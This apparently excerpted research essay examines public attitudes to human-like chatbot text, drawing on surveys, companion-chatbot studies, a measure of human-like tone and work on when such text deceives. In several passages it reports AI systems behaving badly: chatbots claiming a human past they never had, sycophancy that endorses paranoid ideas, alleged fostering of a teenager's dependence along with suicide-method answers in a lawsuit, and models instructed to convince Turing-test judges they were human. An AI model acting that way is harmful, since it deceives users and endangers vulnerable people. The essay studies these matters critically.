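Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) reports the answers of 5,023 US adults to questions related to several of these worries. They answered in June 2025, about a year after the participants in the editing study. The table shortens the questions.

| Subject | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Telling AI from human | How important is it for you to be able to tell whether AI or people made pictures, video and text? | Extremely or very important 76% |
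| Telling AI from human | How confident are you that you could tell? | Extremely or very 12%, somewhat 35%, not too or not at all 53% |
| Dependence | How concerned are you that using AI will make people worse at doing things on their own? | Extremely or very 51%, somewhat 31%, not too or not at all 11% |
| Relationships | Will more use of AI make people better or worse at forming meaningful relationships? | Worse 50%, better 5%, neither 25%, not sure 20% |
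| Mistaking a chatbot for a person | How would you feel if a helpful customer service agent turned out to be a chatbot? | Worse 41%, better 6%, no different 53% |

Most of these questions are about AI in general, so the answers are only a rough guide to opinion about human-like text. A respondent who expects AI to harm relationships may be thinking of sympathetic chatbots or of fake photographs on dating sites.

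The customer service question comes closest to the fear of mistaking a machine for a person, and just over half the respondents said that discovering they had made this mistake would make no difference to them. But 71% would think less of a local candidate if they liked the candidate's speech and then learned that the candidate had used AI to write it. One explanation is that people care whether a human wrote the words mainly when they are judging that human.

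Two surveys of whether Americans think they can spot AI-generated content had opposite headlines, but their results were closer than the headlines suggest. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that many Americans don't trust their own ability to spot it, though 47% were at least somewhat confident. Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* reports a figure of 57%, from a survey of 1,509 adults later that summer. In both surveys, most of the confident people chose "somewhat". Neither survey tested whether people could actually tell the difference.

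Answers in people's own words are closer to those the editing study collected. Pew asked 1,515 people who rated AI's risks to society as high or very high to give their main reason. The most common answer, from 22%, was that AI makes people dependent, lazy or less inclined to think. Another 11% said it is hard to tell what is real, and 11% mentioned bad uses such as scams and hacking. Only 3% said that AI makes us less human, and 2% mentioned a loss of social connection. The answers therefore include deception, fraud, dependence and dehumanisation, although Pew had not warned respondents about human-like text. Emotional manipulation has no category of its own. The figure for dependence may be too high, because Pew had already asked respondents about people losing the ability to do things for themselves.

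Worry about privacy is very common, even though people rarely mention it first. The editing study quoted no participant on privacy, and in the Pew survey only 3% of those who saw high risks gave privacy or security as their main reason. But when *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,119 US adults directly in February 2026, 71% said that more use of AI would make their personal information less secure.

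More US adults think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for emotional support than think the opposite, but they are not a majority. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, report a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. For loneliness, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt, 19% said they do more to help, 14% said neither and 27% were not sure. The gap was similar for depression (36% hurt, 17% help) and smaller for stress (29% hurt, 22% help). Asian adults, whom Pew surveyed only in English, leaned the other way on loneliness, with 37% saying chatbots do more to help and 25% saying they do more to hurt.

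### Users and non-users

These fears would be easier to dismiss if they came mainly from people with no experience of such chatbots. In *Chatbots as Social Companions*, Guingrich and Graziano (2023) surveyed 82 regular users of Replika, recruited through an online forum, and 135 people in the US and UK who did not use it. Users rated how harmful or helpful their relationship with the chatbot had been. Non-users read a description of Replika and rated how they thought such a relationship would affect them. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 (very harmful or very bad) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (very helpful or very good).

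| Question | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on social interactions | 5.16 | 3.86 |
| Effect on relationships with family and friends | 4.84 | 3.80 |
| Effect on self-esteem | 5.57 | 4.15 |
| Depending on the chatbot a lot | 3.91 | 2.29 |

Guingrich and Graziano overstate their results when they write that non-users viewed these relationships as harmful. On each of the first three questions, non-users' average answer was within 0.2 of neutral, and their most common answer was neutral. The groups differ mainly because the users were enthusiastic. On dependence, however, the most common answer among non-users was "very bad", and even users were neutral on average.

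The users' enthusiasm is weak evidence that companion chatbots do people good. Anyone who had a bad time with Replika would probably have quit and left the forum, so the survey would have missed them. Guingrich and Graziano also suggest that non-users may have more human relationships to lose. If so, companion chatbots could be good for current users but bad for non-users who took them up.

In both groups, people who saw the chatbot as more human-like also reported or expected more benefit, with correlations of about 0.5 (1 would be a perfect match). This counts against the idea that human-likeness itself puts people off. It does not show that human-like text causes the benefit, since people who benefit more from a chatbot may come to see it as more human.

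Comparing age groups is another way to check whether inexperience explains the pessimism. According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, young adults are more likely than older ones to turn to chatbots for this. Yet 49% of adults under 30 told Pew that chatbots do more to hurt than help lonely people, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. Much of this gap exists because 40% of the older group were not sure, against 15% of the younger. Among those who chose either "help" or "hurt", about 68% of the youngest and 74% of the oldest chose "hurt". So young adults are about as pessimistic as the oldest group, despite having more experience. However, Pew does not break the answers down by chatbot use, so the pessimists could mostly be among the four in five people under 30 who do not get emotional support from chatbots.

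When surveys ask chatbot users about themselves, most report no effect. Of the 2,605 users in the February 2026 survey, 72% said chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships with other people, 13% said they helped and 15% said they hurt. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness*, a May 2026 survey of 496 US adults, 10% said chatbots had made them less lonely and 5% said lonelier. These figures are far milder than the public's predictions, but they mostly describe people who don't use chatbots for emotional support or companionship and so have little reason to notice a change in their friendships. In the Pew survey, 86% of users looked up information with a chatbot, 20% sought emotional support or advice and 8% wanted companionship.

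People seem to worry more about others than about themselves. In YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems*, 78% of Americans thought they definitely could not have a romantic relationship with a chatbot.

The number of people who use chatbots for company depends heavily on the definition. In Pew's survey, 8% of users said they did so, which amounts to 4% of all adults. Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* reports that 6% have ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with one. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) counts anyone who uses a language model for emotional or social purposes. On that broad definition, their research centre at Elon University puts the figure at 27% of US adults who use the internet (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026). The same person could therefore be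 counted as a "user" in one study and a "non-user" in another.

Some users do describe serious harm. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) analysed 290 accounts of bad experiences with chatbots, about 70% of them with ChatGPT. It identified 19 kinds of chatbot behaviour and 21 kinds of psychological impact, several of which match the editing study's worries. People described relying on a chatbot until their own thinking suffered, growing attached to it, preferring it to human company and withdrawing from others. One felt that talking to it "was the only way I was being heard", and another said it had given them "a false sense of friendship". In about half the accounts, the experience interfered with daily life. The effects lasted a few weeks in 28% of cases and a year or more in about 8%.

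These percentages do not measure how common such harm is, because Chandra and colleagues accepted only people who had experienced mental health problems and had already suffered some negative effect from a chatbot. Participants also had to judge for themselves what the chatbot had caused. But their accounts show that people with direct experience share some of the fears.

Users' complaints also complicate the case against human-like text. Some people objected to human-like replies from companion chatbots, while others who had asked for advice about a personal struggle objected to replies that seemed machine-like. Many complaints had little to do with how human the chatbot seemed. One participant described a chatbot that suggested potentially harmful diet plans to someone with an eating disorder, which would be dangerous however the replies were worded.

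In *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) report hearing many of the same worries in focus groups with 30 technology workers in the United States in late 2023. Some came from experience at work. A policy analyst had left a transport company because AI made forged identity documents so realistic and so numerous that she could not keep up. A researcher who interviews users said that a participant in a remote study had wondered whether the researcher was an AI, and that she now has to prove she is a person. A content manager pointed out that it is easy to accept an answer without checking it when it reads like a person's.

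The workers' jobs influenced what they noticed. Policy staff talked most about fraud, while engineers stressed that other people trusted these systems more than the engineers did. The focus groups cannot show how common these worries are either, because the sample is small and the moderators prompted discussion with statements, including one that human-like AI brings new risks.

### Which replies people prefer

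People could fear the effects of human-like text and still choose it. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, studied the choices themselves. Their measure, HumT, compares how likely a text is after "He said" or "She said" with how likely it is after "It said":

HumT(text) = log [ P("He said" or "She said" + text) ÷ P("It said" + text) ]

P is the probability that GPT-2, an early language model, assigns to the words. The researchers add the probabilities for "He said" and "She said", use at most the first 300 characters of the text and average over 100 runs. "Hello!" gets a positive score because people say it far more often than things do, while computer code gets a negative one. Four students' judgements of samples of chatbot and web text broadly agreed with the scores. HumT measures only tone, so a reply that claimed to have a body might still score low if its prose were dry and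 impersonal.

The researchers calculated HumT for more than 400,000 examples from five collections that record which replies people preferred. Overall, the preferred replies scored lower. The difference was largest in PRISM, which the editing study also used. Preferred replies there averaged 0.04 and rejected ones 0.08. (One sentence in the paper reverses these two scores.) HumT is a natural logarithm, so a score of 0.04 means that a typical preferred reply was about 1.04 times as likely to follow "he said" or "she said" as "it said". For rejected replies the ratio was about 1.08, so the preferred replies were about 4% less human-like on this measure.

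That difference is small, and with so many examples even small differences are statistically significant. It may not reflect a dislike of human-like tone. In one pair, the rejected answer to a programming question began "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the preferred one went straight to the possible methods. The person may have wanted the more useful answer. In another, the rejected reply gave the chatbot's age as 30, which a reader could reject as false.

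Greetings were an exception. In PRISM, the preferred replies to greetings were about 3% more human-like than the rejected ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. The result is plausible, since few people want a chatbot to answer a greeting impersonally.

Cheng and colleagues also found that texts with a more human-like tone, as measured by HumT scores, tended to suggest social closeness (a correlation of 0.87), femininity (0.47), warmth (0.45) and low status (−0.80 with status). The links with femininity and low status raise a concern about stereotypes. Closeness matters because Akbulut and colleagues think it leads to misplaced trust. But Cheng and colleagues measured closeness in much the same way as human-likeness, by comparing phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said", so part of the correlation between the two may come from the method. The correlation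 also does not show that any reader came to trust the text.

For a more direct test, the researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to sound less human. They used 500 pairs of replies in which people had preferred the one with the lower HumT score, and trained the model towards those preferred replies. This method, called DumT, lowered the model's HumT scores and raised its overall score on a standard set of tests from 0.65 to 0.70, although the model did worse on casual chat. Most of the overall gain probably had little to do with tone, because a version trained on 500 pairs chosen without regard to HumT reached 0.68. Simply instructing a model to sound less human worked badly, and people found the results robotic.

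The researchers then recruited 492 people in the United States to compare replies from the original model and the less human-like one. People favoured the less human-like model for 40% of the prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their comments were as divided as those in the editing study. One person disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry", while another preferred a reply because it was "more human and friendly". The test suggests that a company could tone down human-like text without annoying most users, but it is much weaker evidence that users want this.

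### Differences between countries

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, but *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* covers more countries. Before the six-country experiment, the researchers had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 76.2% said they would prefer a more human-like AI system than the one they had just used.

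This seems to contradict the HumT results, probably because the participants had a different idea of what makes a chatbot human-like. When they explained what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% whether it understood their point of view and 23% the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul. People who want a smoother conversation may not want a chatbot that apologises or claims to have eaten dinner. The researchers had also instructed the chatbot not to claim human characteristics, so people who asked for it to be more human-like had not seen the kind of text that most troubled participants in the editing study.

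Opinions varied by country. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot's human-likeness at an average of 3.98 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. People in countries more culturally distant from the United States also had a stronger desire for more human-like AI, so a survey of Americans is a poor guide to what people elsewhere want.

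The six-country experiment also tested how human-like design affects users. People sent more messages to the most human-like version of the chatbot than to the least human-like one. To measure trust, the researchers had participants choose how many of 100 points to hand over to the chatbot in a game with a real reward at stake. The amounts were practically the same for both versions, and the researchers could rule out all but a very small effect. This may be because the human-like design did not make the chatbot seem more competent or intelligent. The conversations were short and harmless, though, and people may respond differently when they need medical advice or comfort in a crisis.

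People in some countries reacted in opposite ways, which the averages don't show. In Brazil, human-like design made people more willing to use the chatbot again, more likely to see it as a friend and, by their own account, more trusting. In Japan, all three fell when the chatbot had a human name and portrait and an informal style but no added warmth. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory because only about 100 people in each country used each version. The Japanese result is still surprising, because owners there have held Buddhist funerals for Sony's robot dogs. The researchers suggest that people who are used to human-like machines expect more of them and notice sooner when the friendliness seems fake.

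## Blurred reality and deception

Someone can enjoy a friendly chatbot, or find its friendliness fake, without being wrong about what it is. The charge of deception concerns people who are wrong. They know they are using a chatbot, but they come to believe that it feels, cares, understands them or remembers a life. (Readers who take the text for a person's face a different problem, impersonation.)

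Participants in the editing study put this worry in phrases such as "blur the lines of reality". As an argument, it needs four premises:

1. The text implies that the chatbot has an inner state or a past experience.
2. The chatbot has no such thing, or nobody has good grounds for saying that it does.
3. The reader comes to believe what the text implies.
4. Somebody is answerable for that belief.

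If all four conditions hold, somebody has deceived the reader, but a single case rarely meets all of them strongly. For example, few adults are likely to believe a chatbot's plainly false claim to have been a teenager. A sympathetic phrase is easier to believe, but it is much less clear what the chatbot is claiming when it uses one.

### What the text implies

The clearest cases are chatbots' claims to have a past. In one exchange from the editing study, a user recalled an earlier politician who, unlike "modern-day Republicans", had not made them shake with rage. The chatbot replied that it had been a teenager "from 08-12" and missed that kind of leadership. A participant changed "teenager" to "young AI". Cheng and colleagues note that the chatbot still claims a human-like past in the new version, and that it is unclear what a "young AI" might be. The edit makes it clear that the speaker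 is a machine, but the claim is still false, since no chatbot of this kind existed in 2008.

Two participants improved a chatbot's statement that it had never seen a homeless person. One wrote that AI tools "do not inhabit the physical world", and the other that AI systems "do not have neighborhoods". Both rewrites remove the false suggestion that the chatbot could have met someone in the street.

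Expressions of sympathy are harder to classify. One view is that "I'm sorry" is a convention, like "Dear Sir", and implies nothing about an inner state. Customers know that a call centre worker who says "I'm sorry for the delay" is not reporting sorrow. One participant reasoned this way about "Great!", marking it as human-like but adding that AI systems often open with a stock phrase to seem friendly. This argument gets weaker as the subject gets more serious. Someone who has just described a breakdown may well take "I'm sorry" as a sign of concern, as it often is between people.

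"I can imagine that feeling" is even harder to judge. A person who says it claims less than "I have felt that", but still suggests that they can call up something of the feeling. The phrase is comforting mainly when read this way. From a chatbot, it could be defended as meaning only that a language model can describe grief accurately and predict what a grieving person will say, but users can't tell from the phrase which reading to choose.

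Fiction is easiest to defend when the user has asked for it. If a user asks a chatbot to play a ship's captain, a line about a brother lost at sea deceives nobody. Cheng and colleagues found that fewer participants flagged such text as human-like when the user had clearly asked for role-play. But some requests only look like invitations to pretend. One message in the study asked, "What's something you came to believe when someone you trust told you about it?" The reply described a friend's advice about looking for the silver lining. The user had not asked the chatbot to play a character, and a truthful reply would have had to say that it had no life story to draw on.

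### Statements no machine could truthfully make

At the 1939 World's Fair, a robot called Elektro said it would like a cigarette and then smoked one, although it had no real wish to smoke. *Robots-Dont-Cry* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2022) opens with this story and then tries to measure how common such statements are in the text that developers use to build chatbots.

The researchers took about 100 short exchanges from each of nine sources and recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Some raters imagined that a futuristic humanoid robot had given the second turn of each exchange, and others imagined a friendly chatbot "from the year 2027". They rated on a five-point scale whether the machine could truthfully say those words. Only 47% of the responses passed the checks for careless answers, which left 286 people and 880 exchanges, with about four ratings per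 exchange. A statement counted as possible if both its mean and median rating reached the midpoint of the scale.

| Source of the statements | Share rated impossible for a machine |
|---|---|
| One-line character descriptions written for chatbot training | About half |
| Replies by Blender, a chatbot built on a language model | About a third |
| Small talk between paired strangers | About 30% |
| Reddit posts | About 20% |
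| Conversations based on Wikipedia articles | About 14% |
| Sympathetic listening, and appeals to give to charity | About 10% |
| Restaurant bookings and similar tasks | Almost none |

A model that imitates small talk will therefore often produce statements that people think no machine could truthfully make, while one trained on bookings rarely will. Surprisingly, raters thought a machine could truthfully say about nine in ten of the sympathetic listening replies, which fits the view that much sympathy is convention. The scoring raised this figure by counting a lukewarm rating as "possible", and some of the replies may have made no claim about the listener.

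The ratings show what people think machines can do, which may differ from what machines can actually do. People often gave little justification for their ratings. Of 215 explanations from people who had given at least one middling or low rating, Gros and colleagues found 80 unclear, and another 25 stated that a machine cannot have feelings or preferences. The chatbots are also several generations old. The largest version of GPT-3, instructed to answer as an AI assistant, still produced about 17% impossible statements, but it was replying to messages chosen because they tended to elicit them. The figure is therefore not an estimate for current assistants.

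The study has a more basic limit as evidence of deception. Half of the character descriptions may be false when a machine repeats them, but the raters who called them impossible would not have believed them. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs better evidence of when such statements deceive people.

### Whether the implication is false

A chatbot's claim to have had a childhood, a friend or a dinner is false on any theory of the mind. Its claims to have feelings are harder to judge, because researchers disagree about whether an AI system could have experiences and how anyone would know.

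In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They defined subjective experience as having a point of view from which one perceives and feels things, including pleasure and pain. The table shows the median estimates.

| Question | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
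| Chance that some AI system has experiences now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that one will by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance that one will by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that none ever will | 10% | 25% |
| If one did, chance that we could tell | 60% | 60% |

The average estimates for 2024 were 12% for researchers and 16% for the public, much higher than the medians, because a minority in each group thought it fairly likely that AI systems already had experiences. Most AI researchers are not experts on consciousness, so their answers don't settle whether AI systems can have experiences. But they do show that people who know how these systems work rarely consider the idea absurd, at least for the coming decades.

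The philosophical literature is divided too. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2024) examines Google's LaMDA and treats claims that any language model is conscious as part of a wider problem of anthropomorphic language in research and journalism. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) sets out an opposing argument, at least for beliefs and goals. People can predict what ChatGPT will write by treating it as a helpful assistant with beliefs and intentions. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that such predictions work so well for humans because beliefs and desires really exist. If so, the success of these predictions with chatbots is some reason to think that chatbots have beliefs and desires too. The argument is much weaker for feelings, since a system could behave predictably without any experience at all, so it would make a chatbot's "I think" easier to defend than its "I'm sad".

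Some critics of human-like text claim more than this evidence allows. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) call artificial selfhood "at present, an explicit lie" and write that machines cannot have emotions or intentions, yet they say in a footnote that they are agnostic about AI sentience. It is hard to hold both positions, because if the question is open, a chatbot's claim to have feelings is unsupported but not known to be false.

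Flat denials have the same fault. The editing study's model answer, "AI systems do not have personal opinions or beliefs", drops the word "I" but takes a side in an unresolved dispute. Šekrst's tests of OLMo 2 suggested that a model's own denial cannot settle that dispute.

A chatbot's claim to have feelings can deceive users whether or not chatbots have feelings. A used-car dealer who says that a car has never been in an accident, without having checked, misleads the buyer even if the statement turns out to be true. A chatbot that writes "I feel sad for you" is similar, because neither the company nor anyone else has grounds for the claim. The honest course is usually to leave such claims out and, if a user asks, to say that whether chatbots have feelings is unsettled.

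### Whether readers believe it

Surveys of whether people think chatbots are conscious give very different results, depending on the question. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) reports a survey by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming in which two-thirds of people thought that tools like ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness. Dreksler and colleagues found a median of 5% in the same year. These results can be compatible, because someone who suspects that ChatGPT has some slight experience could count towards the two-thirds and still think it very unlikely. The Waterloo figure shows that most people do not rule the idea out, but not that they firmly believe it.

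In the later survey *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) asked a question about AI sentience that was closer to a yes or no. The 204 participants had used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Among ChatGPT users, 8.9% believed that some AI system was already sentient and 32.7% that none ever would be. Among Replika users, 27.2% believed that one already was and 16.5% that none ever would be. More than half of each group expected AI to become sentient in the future.

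Replika's more human-like text may not explain the difference in belief between the two groups. Replika users also scored higher on a measure of belief that AI contains a soul or spirit, and people who already believe this may be more drawn to a companion chatbot. The researchers recruited partly through online groups for users of each product, which probably attract the most committed users.

There is better evidence that wording matters. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) describes an earlier survey in which people judged dialogue from language models. Signs that a model was reflecting on itself or expressing emotion made it seem conscious more than its apparent knowledge did. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) adds references to a personal history to these signs, and gives "I might be wrong" as an example of self-reflection. This is a problem for developers,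 because a careful assistant should warn users that an answer may be mistaken. The same cue also made a model seem more conscious to some readers and less so to others, perhaps because some people find an emotional reply fake.

Knowing about AI does not reliably prevent people from believing that it has experiences. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites research in which people more familiar with AI systems were more inclined to attribute experience to them. It also describes the best-known individual case, from 2022, in which a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA was sentient because it could apparently discuss emotions, morality and its own awareness. Google and most scientists who commented rejected the claim.

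Even so, much of what looks like belief may be something weaker. People are polite even to computers they know to be computers, so friendly behaviour is poor evidence of belief. According to *The Embodied Hijack* (2026), a systematic review found that users consistently attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge have none, most reliably when the system produces language and responds to what they have just said. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) points out that these attributions can still have effects, for instance on trust.

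### Attached users and "bounded personhood"

Manoli and colleagues also interviewed 30 of their participants, 15 for each chatbot. They use "bounded personhood" to describe how people feel real closeness to a chatbot without regarding it as a person. A 52-year-old man described himself as married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with it, but he called this a "make-believe" world and was "not ready" to believe that the chatbot had thoughts and emotions. A ChatGPT user doubted that the chatbot was alive but would hesitate to delete the app because that would feel like "killing it".

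Most of the interviewees said that a conversation felt real while it was going on, but that when they stopped to think about it, they concluded it could not be. This may be the best description of what "blurred reality" means for people who know they are using a chatbot. They can work out that the conversation isn't real, but it gives them little reason to think about the question.

The pattern's name describes only about half of the Replika interviewees well, since the others attributed genuine human-like qualities to the chatbot. The ChatGPT users suggested that it understood emotions intellectually but did not experience them. That is close to the weaker reading of "I can imagine that feeling", and it shows that some users can make this distinction without help. All 30 interviewees were heavy users who had volunteered to talk about their chatbot, so the interviews cannot show how common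 either attitude is.

In Babel and colleagues' summary, the philosopher Marchegiani argues that false ideas about a chatbot's humanity undermine users' autonomy by leading them to apply social rules where they don't belong, and that this can happen even when users know they are talking to a chatbot. One woman in the interviews asked what her "ethical obligations" to her Replika were, and regularly backed up their chats for its sake. If Replika has no experiences, she is spending effort on an obligation that does not exist. She might reply that the backups take little effort and that she cannot be sure Replika has no experiences.

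Manoli and colleagues note press headlines warning of "AI-induced psychosis", which describe something much more serious than a mistaken idea about software. A clinical delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly against the evidence, and it need not be about the chatbot. Someone could become convinced of a conspiracy or a special mission while accurately understanding what a language model is. About a quarter of Replika users think AI is already sentient, but that belief alone does not make them delusional, since some AI researchers think it fairly likely.

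If chatbots contribute to delusions, their agreement with users may matter more than their human-like wording. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) points to research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. A chatbot could endorse a paranoid idea in an impersonal style. A warm manner might still make the endorsement more persuasive or keep the conversation going longer, but readers cannot tell from headlines how much agreement or warmth contributed, or whether the person was already becoming ill.

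### Deception without a deceiver

Deception usually implies an intent to mislead, and Babel and colleagues define it as a deliberate act to change someone's beliefs towards something known to be untrue. This definition fits a company that invents a childhood for its chatbot to keep customers, but it fits badly when a model produces "I was a teenager" because it learned from the writing of people who had been teenagers, and nobody at the company chose or saw the sentence. Babel and colleagues nevertheless count human-like design as deceptive whether or not anyone intended to deceive, which contradicts their definition.

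A looser definition avoids the contradiction. Natale (2021), in *Deceitful Media*, uses "banal deception" for the everyday ways in which technologies draw on people's habits of perception, such as hearing a personality in a voice. It has five features. It is so ordinary that people overlook it, it is of some use to them, and they take it for granted without thinking of it as deception. It also leaves gaps for the imagination, as when users of a voice assistant fill in its character. Finally, designers plan for it, using what they know about how people react.

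Banal deception therefore needs designers who aim for an effect, but they need not intend to make users believe something false. Natale writes that users also "actively exploit their own capacity to fall into deception", much as cinema audiences do. For example, people say goodnight to a voice assistant even though they know it will not sleep.

Natale considers the objection that this stretches the word "deception" to cover ordinary perception, and replies that deception is a spectrum with fraud at one end. The reply is only partly convincing. A person who says goodnight to a voice assistant for fun has no false belief, so "deception" seems the wrong word. The concept is more useful for the people Manoli and colleagues interviewed, whose sense of the chatbot changed between the conversation and later reflection. Another definition, which Babel and colleagues attribute to Tarsney, fits their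 experience well. It counts an AI system as deceptive when it leads people away from beliefs they would otherwise endorse. A chatbot would meet that definition if users felt during a chat that somebody cared about them and rejected the idea afterwards, even if nobody had meant to mislead them.

Natale argues that whether a particular case is acceptable depends on its consequences. Babel and colleagues try to be more specific, with four levels based on what a system claims about itself. They use "agency" to mean acting independently towards goals.

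| Level | What the system claims | Example | When it may be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Neither human likeness nor agency | A robot vacuum cleaner | Machines that do not need to converse |
| 1, transparent | Human likeness, with reminders that it is a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot" | Most applications |
| 2, implicit | Agency, without correcting the user's impressions | "I believe in you! Keep going!" | With a strong reason, such as health or learning |
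| 3, explicit | A self with feelings, desires or a lasting identity | "I will miss you if you die" | Rarely, when a life is at stake |

The levels classify systems by what they claim, so they don't account for differences in what people believe. "I believe in you!" from an exercise app probably misleads very few adults. "I learn so much when you read to me!", another of the paper's examples, could easily mislead a child, and somebody would eventually have to tell the child the truth. Babel and colleagues call this the problem of a "Santa Claus AI". The exception for saving lives is also uncomfortable, because "I will miss you" might help a person in crisis, but that person might equally see through it when they are very vulnerable.

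### Who is answerable

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in the UK and the US. About 50% held ChatGPT's designers or creators responsible for false or misleading answers, 21% blamed ChatGPT itself, and 10% blamed users. After encountering such an answer, 54% carried on using ChatGPT as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped.

These figures are weak evidence about false beliefs in a chatbot's feelings, because the survey used "deceptive" to mean poor information. The most common complaints were oversimplified answers (encountered by 54%) and outdated ones (42%). The survey also included only people who had already received a deceptive answer, so it can't measure how common the experience is. Narwane and colleagues cite it to support the idea that human-like cues such as typing dots keep users from thinking critically, but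 a survey of which bad answers people remember can't test that. Its most relevant result may be that a fifth of users blamed ChatGPT itself, as Friedman and Kahn had feared people would.

Narwane and colleagues argue that users help produce the deception by imagining a person behind the model's words. They connect this with a "responsibility gap", Andreas Matthias's term for cases where a learning system behaves in ways that ordinary rules of liability do not cover. They hope that users who recognise their own part in the deception will find it easier to stop contributing to it, and they also call for audits that follow conversations over time.

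Users clearly contribute to the illusion, but this does little to excuse the company, since the victim of a confidence trick also contributes by trusting. Unlike users, the company can test a model before release, find that it claims to have been a teenager, and train it not to. It may be that no one is responsible for a single unexpected sentence, but the company is responsible once it knows that such sentences are common.

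The argument about users' complicity is weakest for children, as Narwane and colleagues partly concede when they discuss the lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued the company in 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gradually became his main source of companionship, reinforced his emotional dependence, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from seeking help from other people. Narwane and colleagues see the case as an example of banal deception because the features at issue were an agreeable manner and empathetic language, not a visible trick.

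That classification is doubtful even if every allegation is true. The alleged harms are dependence and dangerous answers, and neither requires that Adam Raine believed ChatGPT was conscious. Narwane and colleagues write that deception occurs when a user begins to treat the AI as an emotional partner. But Manoli and colleagues interviewed several people who treated a chatbot this way while doubting that it felt anything.

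## Impersonation and fraud

The danger behind the fears of impersonation and fraud in the editing study is that people who mistake a chatbot for a human may hand over money or secrets, because they assume the writer is a real person with a reputation to lose. People who know they are using a chatbot can remind themselves of that when its friendliness becomes convincing, but people who think a human is writing can't.

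The worry covers four situations, and the deceiver is different in each.

| Situation | Who deceives whom | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot claims to be human | The company misleads its own users, at least once it knows the model does this | A companion persona that insists it is real |
| An operator hides that its agent is a machine | A business, campaign or research team misleads customers or readers | AI accounts in an online debate |
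| A criminal uses a model to pose as a stranger | The criminal deceives the victim | A romance scam |
| Someone makes a model imitate a particular person | Whoever runs the model deceives that person's acquaintances, and may also wrong the person | A "digital twin" that answers a friend's messages |

A chatbot that claims to be human makes a false statement about what it is, but people can use chatbots to deceive others without such a statement. An operator can leave out the label that tells users they are talking to a chatbot, and a scammer who pastes a model's sentences into a chat can truthfully say that a human is sending them.

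### How well people can tell

People were bad at recognising AI text before ChatGPT existed. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, had 4,600 people judge self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings. Some came from real profiles and the rest from language models. In the three main experiments, people were right 50% to 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Paying them for correct answers or telling them after each judgement whether they were right made little difference.

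Participants took "I", a warm tone and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but "I" and family were no more common in the human profiles than in the AI ones. They took bad grammar as a sign of AI, although it was more common in the human profiles. When the researchers picked out AI profiles with features that people associated with human writers, participants judged 66% of them to be human, compared with 52% of the profiles that humans had written. Participants in the editing study removed many of these same features. Adding them can make text seem more human without any improvement in the model.

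A conversation should be harder to fake than a profile, because a profile cannot answer questions. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) tested this with the game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, then said which was the person. The researchers ran 1,023 five-minute games with two groups, 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific. They later ran 396 games of 15 minutes with another 205 people.

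Some models received brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. Others also received the persona of a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often judges picked the AI system as the human. A score of 50% means that judges could not tell the difference.

| AI system | Persona | Length of game | Judged to be the human |
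|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 15 minutes | 17% |

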